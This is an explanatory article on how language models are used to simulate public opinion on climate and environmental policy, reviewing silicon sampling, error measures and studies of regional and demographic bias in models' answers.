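# How language models misrepresent regions and social groups when they simulate public opinion on climate and environmental policy

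## How can a language model be used to simulate climate opinion, and how is the result checked?

Surveys are the usual way to find out what a population thinks about climate change. A polling firm asks a sample of people the same questions, and analysts weight the answers so that the sample matches the population in age, gender, education and similar traits. Since about 2022, some researchers have put survey questions to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and used the replies to estimate how people would answer. This costs far less than interviewing people. At least seven US federal agencies use AI tools for related work, such as sorting public comments, according to *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

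A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which a model gives "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one. Changing "come" to "eat" reverses this. The program picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model learns these probabilities from a very large body of text, and developers have usually tuned it afterwards to answer people helpfully. It has no access to anyone's actual opinions. It can only continue a text that contains a survey question, and the words before the question change the continuation.

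### Three ways to get an opinion out of a model

The simplest way to simulate climate opinion with a language model is to ask it a survey question without adding anything to the prompt. The reply is the model's default answer and doesn't represent any particular person or group. To read it as public opinion, a researcher has to compare it with the answers of real groups and see which is closest. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) took the human answers for that comparison from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with one distribution of answers for the US public as a whole and one for each of 60 demographic groups.

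Alternatively, the researcher can tell the model whom to answer for. The model then plays a simulated respondent, and many simulated respondents together make a silicon sample. The description of the person is the profile. Here is one that Kim and colleagues give as an example, piece by piece:

| Trait | Wording in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Age, race, gender | "You are a 40 year old White, non-Hispanic male" |
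| Education | "with a bachelor's degree or higher" |
| Income | "with a household income of $100,000 or more." |
| Politics | "You consider yourself somewhat conservative and identify as Republican." |
| Region | "You live in the West." |
| Religion | "You are religious." |

The model was given a profile and then a question, such as "How worried are you about global warming?", with four numbered answers: 1 for "not at all worried", 2 for "not very worried", 3 for "somewhat worried" and 4 for "very worried". It had to reply with only a number. Kim and colleagues based each profile on one of 978 real people who had answered the same questions in a national survey, so each simulated answer could be compared with that person's own. Six models answering 20 questions for each profile gave an expected total of 117,360 answers. The profiles left out people's environmental activities and earlier views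 on climate policy. Such details improve predictions, but they come close to giving the model the answer, and agencies seldom have them.

The last method is to ask the model directly for the population figure, without simulating individuals. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) had four models estimate what percentage of their compatriots people in each of 125 countries believe are willing to pay towards climate action. Some prompts gave only the country's name, while others added average age, education, income, temperature or the share of people who had said they would pay. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates were off by an average of 7.6 percentage points with the name alone and 5.4 with the actual share added. Some of a model's apparent knowledge of a country can therefore come from a survey result that the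 researcher supplied. A direct estimate is also a single number, so it doesn't show how divided the public is unless the researcher asks for that too.

Profiles produce a spread of answers, but its width depends on a setting called temperature. Suppose that for one profile a model gives "very worried" a probability of 60% and "somewhat worried" 40%. Drawing many answers at random reproduces that split, but at a temperature of zero the model always returns its most likely answer, so every answer is "very worried". Kim and colleagues chose zero so that others could repeat their runs, except with GPT-5, one of their six models, which permits only a temperature of 1. They also tried temperatures up to 1 on prompts without profiles and found virtually no effect on the averages or the variance. Perhaps the models had already assigned nearly all the probability to one answer, or perhaps a second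 setting, which confined each draw to the most likely options, limited the variety.

### Silicon samples and algorithmic fidelity

The idea of simulated respondents comes from Argyle and colleagues, political and computer scientists at Brigham Young University who worked with GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. They argued that GPT-3 contained many biases, each resembling the outlook of a real group, rather than the single, uniform bias that most discussion at the time assumed. They also argued that the right description in a prompt would make the model respond with the matching bias. They called this property algorithmic fidelity, meaning the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in real populations.

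"Out of One, Many" calls for evidence that a model meets at least four criteria. People should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. A reader should be able to infer from an answer what sort of person the profile described. The answer should follow naturally from the profile in form, tone and content. The relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in comparable human data. The paper sets no numerical threshold but calls for repeated support across many groups, measures and data sources. It does not require a model to reproduce any specific individual. Only the fourth criterion concerns the accuracy of a climate estimate, since fluent but stereotyped answers could meet the other three.

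Silicon sampling was their remedy for an obvious flaw, namely that the people whose writing fills the internet are not a cross-section of any electorate. If V is a vote and B a person's background, the overall result is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

By default, a language model supplies both P(B), its own skewed mix of backgrounds, and P(V | B), the answers it gives for each kind of person. Silicon sampling replaces P(B) with the mix of backgrounds in a representative survey. This corrects the composition of the sample but doesn't change P(V | B), which is the source of most of the problems in simulating climate opinion.

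The results for voting were good. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Its average probability of a Republican vote was 0.391 for 2012, 0.432 for 2016 and 0.472 for 2020, against real shares of 0.404, 0.477 and 0.412. The error was largest in 2020, the only election held after the model's training text ended and the only one in which it overestimated the Republican vote. In another test, 2,873 people judged short lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans. They thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

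The voting profiles, however, included party and ideology, which together nearly determine how an American votes. Simulated and real votes correlated at 0.90 or more among all respondents in all three years, but among pure independents the correlations were 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02. Argyle and colleagues reply, fairly, that political scientists also find independents hard to predict, but this also means the test was easiest where the profile carried the most information. They limited their conclusion to US politics and wanted researchers to establish fidelity for each model and topic before relying on it. Success in simulating votes in 2016 is therefore no evidence that a model can simulate worry over global warming in Ohio, and even less so in Niger.

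### The human surveys

The main benchmark for the United States is Climate Change in the American Mind, a survey that Yale and George Mason universities have run since 2008, in recent years about twice a year. Its respondents come from a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits by randomly selecting phone numbers and addresses, and people without internet access are lent a computer. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,068 adults interviewed in April 2026. Of these, 66% were at least somewhat worried about global warming, including 29% who were very worried. Asked whether it was happening, 68% said yes, 16% said no and 16% did not know. Simulations tend to leave out that last group. Kim and colleagues, for example, used the December 2024 wave but gave the models no "don't know" option and dropped the 22 people who had chosen it.

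The survey's margin of error is 3 points either way for the whole sample, but it grows quickly for smaller groups. The 978 people in the comparison included 105 Black respondents, for whom a percentage near 50% is uncertain by almost 10 points either way. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), which uses Pew polls, includes groups with as few as 20 respondents, for which the same calculation gives a margin of more than 20 points. The paper also notes that some apparent error may be a real change of opinion, because Pew collected the answers between 2017 and 2021, the models' training text ends between 2024 and 2026, and the prompts name no date.

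*Peoples Climate Vote Report 2024* (Flynn, Tovar Jardon and colleagues, 2024) covers more of the world, with 73,765 telephone interviews in 77 countries and 87 languages, carried out for the United Nations Development Programme with people aged 15 and over. Asked whether their country should strengthen, weaken or maintain its climate commitments, 80% said strengthen. The figure was 89% in the least developed countries and 66% in both Russia and the United States. Support for replacing fossil fuels quickly was 72% worldwide, ranging from 16% in Russia to 89% in Italy, Nigeria and Türkiye.

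The exact wording of the questions matters when comparing these results with a simulation. One of the survey's best-known results, that 53% of people are more worried than last year, measures a change, so someone who was extremely worried in both years would answer "about the same". The American survey's scale stops at "very worried", while this survey's separate question on the next generation offers five levels of worry, up to "extremely worried". This survey's results are also uncertain because the response rate was only 6.8% overall and 1.0% in Mexico. Weighting by age, gender and education cannot show whether the people who hung up cared less about the climate.

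The Global Climate Change Survey, part of the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022, asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. As Powdthavee and Geiger recount, 69% said they would, and 89% wanted their government to do more. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of their fellow citizens would give the money. Because people everywhere underestimate this support, a reader may think a simulated public in which 70% would pay is inflated when it is about right.

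People face a harder choice in the World Values Survey, which covers values in general. They choose between giving priority to the environment, even if growth slows and some jobs are lost, and giving priority to growth and jobs, even if the environment suffers. People split on this far more evenly than on whether to do more. The data site Voxdash's tabulation of the third wave, from the 1990s, shows 50% for the environment and 43% for growth. According to the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), the survey's preferred design is a full probability sample of adults. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, with India added late in 2023. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, the file that combines its data with that wave has more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions. An eighth wave began in January 2024. Until its data are available, researchers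 are comparing current models with opinions that are four to nine years old.

### Measuring the gap

An invented example shows what the measures detect. Suppose a real public and a simulated one answer the worry question as follows, with answers coded from 4 down to 1 as in *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024), a comparison of political bias in language models.

| Answer | Code | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
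| Very worried | 4 | 40% | 70% |
| Somewhat worried | 3 | 35% | 25% |
| Not very worried | 2 | 15% | 5% |
| Not at all worried | 1 | 10% | 0% |

A newspaper would probably report the topline, which is the result for everyone. Here, 75% of real people are at least somewhat worried, compared with 95% of simulated people, an overstatement of 20 points. If the newspaper reported only the "very worried", the overstatement would be 30 points. The mean avoids that choice of cut-off. It is 0.40×4 + 0.35×3 + 0.15×2 + 0.10×1 = 3.05 for the real public and 3.65 for the simulated one, a signed error of +0.60. The same calculation for a single group gives the subgroup error. Kim and colleagues use a positive sign when the model makes a group look more favourable to climate action than it is, and a negative sign when it makes the group look less favourable.

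The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures disagreement. It is 0.95 for the real answers and 0.33 for the simulated ones. Dividing simulated by real gives a variance ratio of about 0.35, so the simulation is missing roughly two thirds of the real variance. This is a larger loss than Kim and colleagues found, with an average ratio of 0.72 over their 20 questions. The ratio depends partly on the mean, because a public whose average is near the top of the scale has little room to disagree. Even the most polarised public possible with a mean of 3.65, made up entirely of 4s and 1s, would have a variance of only 0.93. The ratio also mixes disagreement within groups with differences between groups, and a model can get one right and the other wrong.

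Another way to compare two sets of answers is to calculate the share that would have to change for the sets to match. In the example, 10% of the simulated public would have to move from "very worried" to each of the three other answers, for a total of 30%. In general, this share is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets' percentages for each answer.

Jensen-Shannon distance serves the same purpose and comes from information theory. In words, it averages the real and simulated distributions into a midpoint, measures how far each lies from that midpoint, averages the two results and takes the square root. With P for the real shares, Q for the simulated ones and M = ½(P + Q),

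JS distance = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ), where KL(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ).

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. In the example it is about 0.32. The two distributions are compared with their midpoint instead of directly with each other because KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, becomes infinite when the simulated public never gives an answer that real people chose, as happens here with "not at all worried". The distance does not show whether the model overstates or understates worry. It also ignores the order of the answers, so confusing "very" with "somewhat" counts as much as confusing "very" with "not at all".

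Some papers report a chi-squared test, which checks whether the gap between real and simulated answers is too large to be chance. The chi-squared value is a poor guide to the size of the gap because it also grows with the number of respondents. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) compared real and simulated answers to a climate question with five options. The chi-squared value was 1,025 for white Americans and 29 for Hispanic Americans because the survey had far more white respondents. The KL divergence, which measures the size of the gap, was slightly larger for Hispanic Americans, at 0.43 against 0.37.

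The usual summary of accuracy across many groups or countries is the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors in percentage points, regardless of direction. It should be reported with the average signed error, which shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall. In the 125-country study by Powdthavee and Geiger, people underestimated their compatriots' willingness to pay by 28.7 points on average, counting each country equally. Given all the background data, GPT-4o mini predicted an underestimate of 15.4 points, which is 13.3 points too small. Its mean absolute error was almost the same, at 13.2, so it must have erred in one direction nearly everywhere. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted 27.3 points with a mean absolute error of 4.6, so its errors went both ways and largely cancelled. Correlation would have hidden much of the contrast between models, because it can be high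 when a model ranks countries correctly but gets every figure wrong. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini had similar correlations, 0.67 and 0.60, though GPT-4o mini's mean absolute error was nearly twice as large.

### Resemblance, accuracy and fairness

Studies of simulated opinion often appear to disagree when they have tested different things. A study of default answers tests whose views the model's answers most resemble when the prompt doesn't specify whom to represent. It cannot show how well the model simulates a particular group when given a profile. For example, a model whose default answers match those of liberal Americans may still represent conservatives accurately when given a conservative profile, or it may caricature them.

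Accuracy concerns the answers a model gives after it is told whose opinion to simulate. Measuring it means comparing simulated conservatives with real conservatives, or an estimate for Kenya with a survey in Kenya. The model's default answer is not part of the comparison.

An accurate national average can hide errors that differ between groups. Suppose a country consists of two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 60% of the other worried about global warming. A model that estimates 70% for both gets the national figure right, but it is 10 points too low for the more worried group and 10 points too high for the less worried one, so it misses the difference between them entirely. By contrast, a model that overstates worry by 15 points for every group is inaccurate, but its error is the same for each group, and a user who knew about it could subtract the 15 points.

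## Do language models answer from a European and American point of view?

On general questions about values and politics, language models' default answers are usually closer to those of Americans, Canadians and western Europeans than to those of people elsewhere. This includes several Chinese models. But the main cross-country comparison on climate change found no such lean. The models' answers were far from those of people in every country, and most models expressed more concern than people in most countries do. The two results are compatible, but the climate study is too weak to rule out a modest Western lean.

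### Which Americans the early models resembled

The first large comparison, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, covered only the United States. It put 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the probability each model gave to each answer letter with the answers Pew had collected. To score similarity, it calculated the average number of steps people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other, divided that by the longest possible move, and subtracted the result from 1. For the invented publics with 40% and 70% very worried, the average move is 0.6 steps out of a possible 3, so the score is 0.80.

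Each of the 60 demographic groups resembled the US public more closely than any of the nine models did. Across all topics, most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. This comparison doesn't measure how well the models' climate answers matched the public's.

The models trained only to continue internet text gave answers most like those of American moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with lower incomes. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, well-educated and well-off Americans. The scores below compare davinci, an untuned OpenAI model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned using people's ratings of its answers.

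| Group | davinci (untuned) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model was less like every group, including liberals, though people often cite this result as showing that tuning made models liberal. The score fell by 0.053 for liberals and by 0.111 for the very conservative, and liberals ended up closest because their score fell least. The scores fell mainly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is higher than his rating among real Democrats. Developers had published only partial descriptions of their models, so other differences between the two may also have contributed.

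The models' political lean also varied by topic. Even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. A model's general lean is therefore weak evidence about its answers on any one subject, including climate change.

### Comparisons between countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to the rest of the world in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They gave one tuned model from Anthropic, their employer, 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The model's default answers were most similar to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

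The model's answers could be far from those of even the most similar country. One question asked people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose it. The model was closest to the Americans, but still differed from them by about 40 percentage points.

The researchers then asked the model how someone from a named country would respond. For countries such as China and Russia, its answers became most similar to those of the country named, but on some questions they changed far too much. About 31% of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked to answer as a Russian. When answering as a Russian, it also gave "morally acceptable" only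 0.5%, though 42.1% of Russians had chosen it. The model's explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity, so naming the country seems to have prompted a stereotype of Russians.

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), a study by Harvard researchers, found a similar ranking of countries with one of OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers drew 1,000 answers from the model for each World Values Survey question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The cleaned data had 262 variables. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands, and furthest from those from nations such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

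Their best-known figure is a correlation of −0.70. To calculate it, they first correlated each nation's average answers with GPT's across all the variables, which gave one similarity score per nation. They then correlated those scores with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 nations. The more culturally distant a nation was, the less similar its answers tended to be to GPT's. Similarity also rose with national wealth and internet use, much as Powdthavee and Geiger later found their climate estimates to be less accurate in poorer, less connected countries.

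In a less quoted result that bears directly on climate, Atari and colleagues also reduced the survey to its main dimensions of variation and found that GPT was an outlier from all human populations on two of them. GPT was closest to Western nations but still unlike any nation.

### Newer models

The ranking has changed little with newer models. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared answers from models including GPT-5, Qwen2.5 and two versions of DeepSeek with survey answers from 66 countries and regions, using 144 questions from the World Values Survey and the same similarity score as the American study. They asked each model to write out a percentage for every answer instead of reading letter probabilities. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, against 0.788 with Myanmar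 and 0.786 with Egypt. GPT-5 had the highest average across countries, at 0.862.

Some countries score well because their opinions are close to the world average. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues also scored the average of all the countries' answers against each country. Compared with this baseline, DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States as expected, closer than expected to some other developed countries, and less close than expected to most of the rest. Chile and Mongolia had looked well represented, but the model was less close to them than expected.

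The prompt told each model to base its percentages on how "humans may respond", so these scores compare each country with the model's estimate of people in general, which is not quite the model's default answer. If that estimate looks American, anyone who asks a model what "people" think will get a skewed reply. That differs from a skew in the answers a model gives when asked for its own view.

The two studies disagree about whether it helps to ask in the local language. When Durmus and colleagues translated questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the answers were still closest to those of people in the United States, Canada and parts of Europe. Liu and colleagues tested eight languages and found that translation improved the match in more than 82% of 240 combinations of model, country and prompting method. Part of the explanation is that Liu and colleagues counted any improvement, whereas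 Durmus and colleagues looked at which country the answers matched best. Asking in Chinese raised DeepSeek-R1's score with China from 0.817 to 0.850, still below its 0.897 with the United States in English. Liu and colleagues also used newer models and a different way of eliciting answers.

### Chinese models

Chinese models also answer moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people, which suggests that the viewpoint does not simply come from the developer's country. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries. It used a questionnaire on moral values and 19 World Values Survey items on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia or casual sex can be justified. All 20 models answered more like Americans. On the 19 items, this tendency was slightly weaker in the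 Chinese models, but the difference was about a tenth the size of the tendency. Prompting in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the tendency only a little.

A few items account for much of the gap. The models and the Americans were both more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment, than the Chinese respondents. None of the 19 items concerns the environment.

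Results with broader measures of culture are less uniform. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) used a 24-question survey that scores countries on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They counted a model as strongly aligned with a country if its scores were within 15 points of the country's on average. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 all aligned strongly with the United States, and none of them came near China's scores under any prompt. The only model that aligned strongly with China was GPT-4.1, an American model, when asked in Chinese. The older GPT-4, asked in English, was nearer to China than to the United States, though not close to either.

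*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that the Chinese models differed when working in Chinese. Qwen matched published scores for Chinese culture on every dimension, while DeepSeek was closer to the American models on acceptance of unequal power and was the most indulgent of all the models. The developer's country therefore matters in some cases, but a Chinese developer doesn't guarantee Chinese answers. The result depends on the model and on the topic, such as sexual morality or authority.

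A good match can also be misleading. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, gave models the profiles of 2,000 Chinese respondents and asked whether a rich person deserves better medical care. Qwen2.5 was right for 54% of them and DeepSeek-V3 for 36%, but Qwen2.5 had given the same answer for nearly every low-income profile, and that answer happened to be common. Only the American survey covered climate change, and there DeepSeek-V3 was about as accurate as Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Because the models were given detailed profiles, this result doesn't show whose climate views they resemble without them.

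### Climate opinion in 72 countries

*AI and Climate Change Discourse* (Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how closely models' answers on climate resemble public opinion. It compares eight models with the results of the UN Development Programme's 2024 climate survey, which were publicly available for 72 countries. Three were the large commercial models GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2. The other five were small enough for researchers to run on their own machines: Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini from the United States, Ministral 8B from France, and DeepSeek 7B and Qwen2.5 7B from China.

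Each model received the survey's 15 questions in English and was told to reply with a single letter. The researchers took only the model's scores for the answer letters and converted them into probabilities that added up to 100%. They then measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between these probabilities and each country's answers, and averaged it over the questions. They also compared the models with four blocs: the G7 group of rich democracies, the BRICS group of large emerging economies, the oil exporters of OPEC and the Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN.

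The models were far from the publics of all 72 countries, and no bloc was notably closer than the others. If the models had a Western viewpoint, their distances to the G7 countries should have been clearly below average, but they were not. Qwen2.5 did not resemble the Chinese public either. The median distance from a model to its closest country was 0.34, compared with a median of 0.13 between geographically or culturally similar countries. A distance of 0.34 is slightly more than the 0.32 between the invented publics in which 40% and 70% of people were very worried.

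To see what opinions the models were expressing, Locatelli and colleagues turned each set of answers into an average score per question, leaving out one question whose answers had no natural order. They then used factor analysis to find groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. The three groups it found accounted for 69.4% of the variation in total. Depending on the group, a lower score means stronger support for future action, a greater effect of climate change on daily life and worry, or a better rating of present efforts. The models are listed from most to least supportive of future action.

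| Model | Future action | Daily life | Present action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 4.77 | 5.87 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4o | 4.84 | 4.36 | 5.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.88 | 4.44 | 6.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.91 | 4.05 | 4.18 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.99 | 6.03 | 4.82 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5.06 | 5.19 | 3.99 |
| Ministral 8B | 5.38 | 6.36 | 6.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.12 | 8.53 | 7.10 |

Six of the eight models scored close to 5 on future action, which put them among the most supportive of all the publics and models compared. Most also expressed more concern about daily life than the average person in most countries. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which expressed less. The models disagreed widely on present action. That score depends mainly on two questions about how well the respondent's country and big businesses are addressing climate change. A low score mostly means that the model rated their efforts favorably,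 so the paper's description of all three scores as degrees of concern fits this one poorly.

Larger models from other companies also express high concern. Li and Yu (2026), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, answer a survey of US retail investors. All ten described themselves as highly concerned about climate change, while the real investors were spread across low, moderate and high concern. In a companion survey of fund managers, the models also rated the importance of environmental and social performance similarly, whichever country their developer was in. The prompts asked for investors' views, so these results can't show which country a model resembles by default, but they make it unlikely that the high concern is limited to small models.

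### Telling a model to answer as a citizen

Locatelli and colleagues also told GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B to answer as "a typical citizen" of each country. This often brought the models' answers closer to that country's, especially for GPT-4o, but it did not work reliably, and for Pakistan it helped neither model. Llama 3.1 8B did not improve for several African, Middle Eastern and South Asian countries, and in some cases the instruction made the match worse. The researchers suggest this may be because the model is small and only about 8% of its training text was not in English. Even for Americans, detailed profiles do not reliably help small models. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found no clear overall gain for two such models.

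The wording of the instruction may have limited the improvement. If 60% of a country's people want faster action and 40% don't, the typical citizen wants faster action. A model that follows the instruction perfectly should therefore put nearly all its probability on that answer, even though its output is then compared with the 60–40 split. Asking the model to estimate what share of the country's people hold each view would have been a fairer test.

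### Why both results can hold

The general studies rank countries by how closely they match a model's answers, so some country always comes first, even if the match is poor. Atari and colleagues found that GPT was closest to Western nations but also an outlier among all nations. Locatelli and colleagues drew attention to this second kind of result. On the question about democracy and the economy, for example, a model can be 40 points away from Americans and 80 points away from Russians. Whether that counts as a Western viewpoint depends on whether one compares the two distances or considers only the distance from Americans.

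The subject of the question also matters. In the study by Haslett and colleagues, the questions that separate Americans from Chinese people concern sex, family and punishment, on which Western publics differ sharply from many others. Climate opinion doesn't divide the world in the same way. In the UN survey, people in Italy and Nigeria were equally keen to replace fossil fuels quickly, and people in the least developed countries were much more likely than Americans to want stronger climate commitments. A model that always answered "strengthen" to the question about commitments would be closer to the least developed countries than to the United States, even if it had learned that answer entirely from American text.

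Part of the large distance also comes from the method. Tuned models tend to put too much probability on one answer option, which alone creates distance from any divided public. Suppose that on a question with two answers, 60% of people in one country and 70% in another choose the first, and a model gives that answer all its probability. The two countries are only 0.09 apart, but the model is 0.49 from one and 0.41 from the other, even though it picked the majority answer in both. This concentration also pushes a model's average towards the end of the scale, so it can exaggerate concern.

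Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because Durmus and colleagues also used letter probabilities and still found a Western lean. But they used 2,556 questions, and the climate study used 15. Locatelli and colleagues report that distances had a standard deviation of more than 0.12 across questions, even for a model's closest country. With 15 questions, each average is uncertain by roughly 0.06 either way, so a modest lean towards one bloc could easily have gone unnoticed.

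### Questions about a country the model doesn't have

The questions are a more serious problem. Seven of the 15 are about "your country", including how well it is addressing climate change and whether it should strengthen its commitments. Two more are about extreme weather in the respondent's community and the family's big decisions. A model has no country, community or family, and the default prompt didn't supply any. When Liu and colleagues chose their questions, they removed those that required a nationality or personal experience. The general and climate studies therefore differ in both topic and the kind of question used.

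The question about how well "your country" is doing contributed most to the overall pattern of distances. The models were much closer to real publics on the two questions that contributed least, which were about international cooperation and climate education in schools. Part of the result therefore reflects how a model handles a question that doesn't apply to it.

Asking for a single letter adds other distortions. Locatelli and colleagues asked the models for "the correct alternative according to you", a phrase that suits an exam better than an opinion poll. They also found that every model tended to choose answers close in meaning to the question, with correlations from about 0.3 to 0.5. They don't describe testing the answers in a different order, as both the American study and Liu and colleagues did.

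### How strong is the claim for climate?

There is good evidence that language models lean Western on values in general, and the United States and other English-speaking countries are usually among the closest matches to their answers. Different research groups have found this lean with different surveys and with models from 2023 to 2025, although there are exceptions for GPT-4 and Qwen.

The claim that language models answer from a European and American point of view is unproven for climate. The one broad comparison found no lean towards the G7, but it used only 15 questions, most of them put to models that could not sensibly answer them, which is too few to rule out a lean. General studies don't settle the question either, because a model's lean varies by topic and climate opinion doesn't follow the usual divide between the West and the rest of the world. There is better evidence that most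 of the models tested express strong concern and support for action, with a spread of answers that matches no country's public. An official who takes a chatbot's description of public opinion on climate policy as roughly the American or European view would therefore probably be wrong about those publics too.

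## Are simulated climate opinions less accurate for poorer and less connected countries?

Language models told to answer for a particular person or country have generally been least accurate outside the West. It is much less certain that poverty and poor internet access explain this. In a six-country test on the environment, a model was almost as inaccurate for Japan and Singapore as for South Africa. In the largest country-level test, which covered what people believe about their compatriots, models given only a country's name could not distinguish between countries at all, whether rich or poor.

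### Environment or growth in six countries

In *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, Qu and Wang (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, the profiles of real respondents to the World Values Survey from 2010 to 2014. Each profile included the person's ethnicity, sex, age, education and social class, plus five details about their environmental attitudes and behaviour, such as whether they belonged to an environmental organisation or had joined a demonstration. The model then had to choose environmental protection, economic growth or neither, and it answered 100 times for each profile. The simulation used Swedish, Portuguese or Japanese where the original survey had.

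To compare each simulated person with the real one, Qu and Wang used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and pₑ the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When they kept only the Americans who had chosen either the environment or growth, 66.8% of the answers matched and kappa was 0.27, which means that about 55% would have matched by chance.

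Qu and Wang give the scores for the United States, Japan and South Africa. The approximate scores below follow from the correlations they report between kappa and the three traits in the table.

| Country | Kappa | Western | Developed | Mainly English-speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.239 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sweden | about 0.19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | about 0.06 | No | Yes | Yes |
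| Brazil | about 0.04 | No | No | No |
| Japan | 0.024 | No | Yes | No |
| South Africa | 0.006 | No | No | Yes |

Kappa correlated at 0.97 with being Western, 0.56 with being developed and 0.10 with speaking English. With only six countries, the first figure mostly reflects the United States and Sweden doing better than the other four. Wealth or internet access doesn't easily explain why Japan and Singapore did worse, since both are rich and well connected. Language doesn't easily explain Singapore's result either, since its questions were in English.

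A kappa near zero may arise because the model has learned little about Japan, or because belonging to an environmental organisation predicts people's priorities less well there than in the United States. A statistical model fitted to the same profiles would have helped to separate these explanations, but Qu and Wang don't report one.

Even the American score depended on the environmental details. Without them, only 38.1% of answers matched and kappa was 0.000, as happens when a model gives everyone the same answer. Demographic traits alone worked better for simulating how Americans would vote, with a kappa of 0.145, which rose to 0.306 when political ideology was added. So even in the country it simulated best, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance at predicting environmental priorities from age, sex, ethnicity, education and class, which are often the only traits a census provides.

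The direction of the error also depended on the topic. Simulated Americans chose the Democrats 16.3 points more often than real Americans did, but chose the environment 6.1 points less often.

Within the United States, the simulated answers on the environment matched real ones slightly better for men than for women. They also matched better for older people, the upper and middle classes, and people with a university education. Among ethnic groups, they matched best for White Americans and those in the survey's "other" category. As in the comparison between countries, the better-off were easier to simulate. However, kappa only measures how well the answers match, so these results don't show whether the model made women or working-class people look more or less green than they are.

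Naming a country changes a model's answers. When Qu and Wang gave GPT-3.5 Turbo profiles of Americans but told it the people were Japanese, it predicted the Americans' votes much less accurately. This is expected if the model takes the country into account, but it doesn't show that the new answers were closer to those of real Japanese people. Prompts to answer as a typical citizen had mixed effects in Locatelli and colleagues' study.

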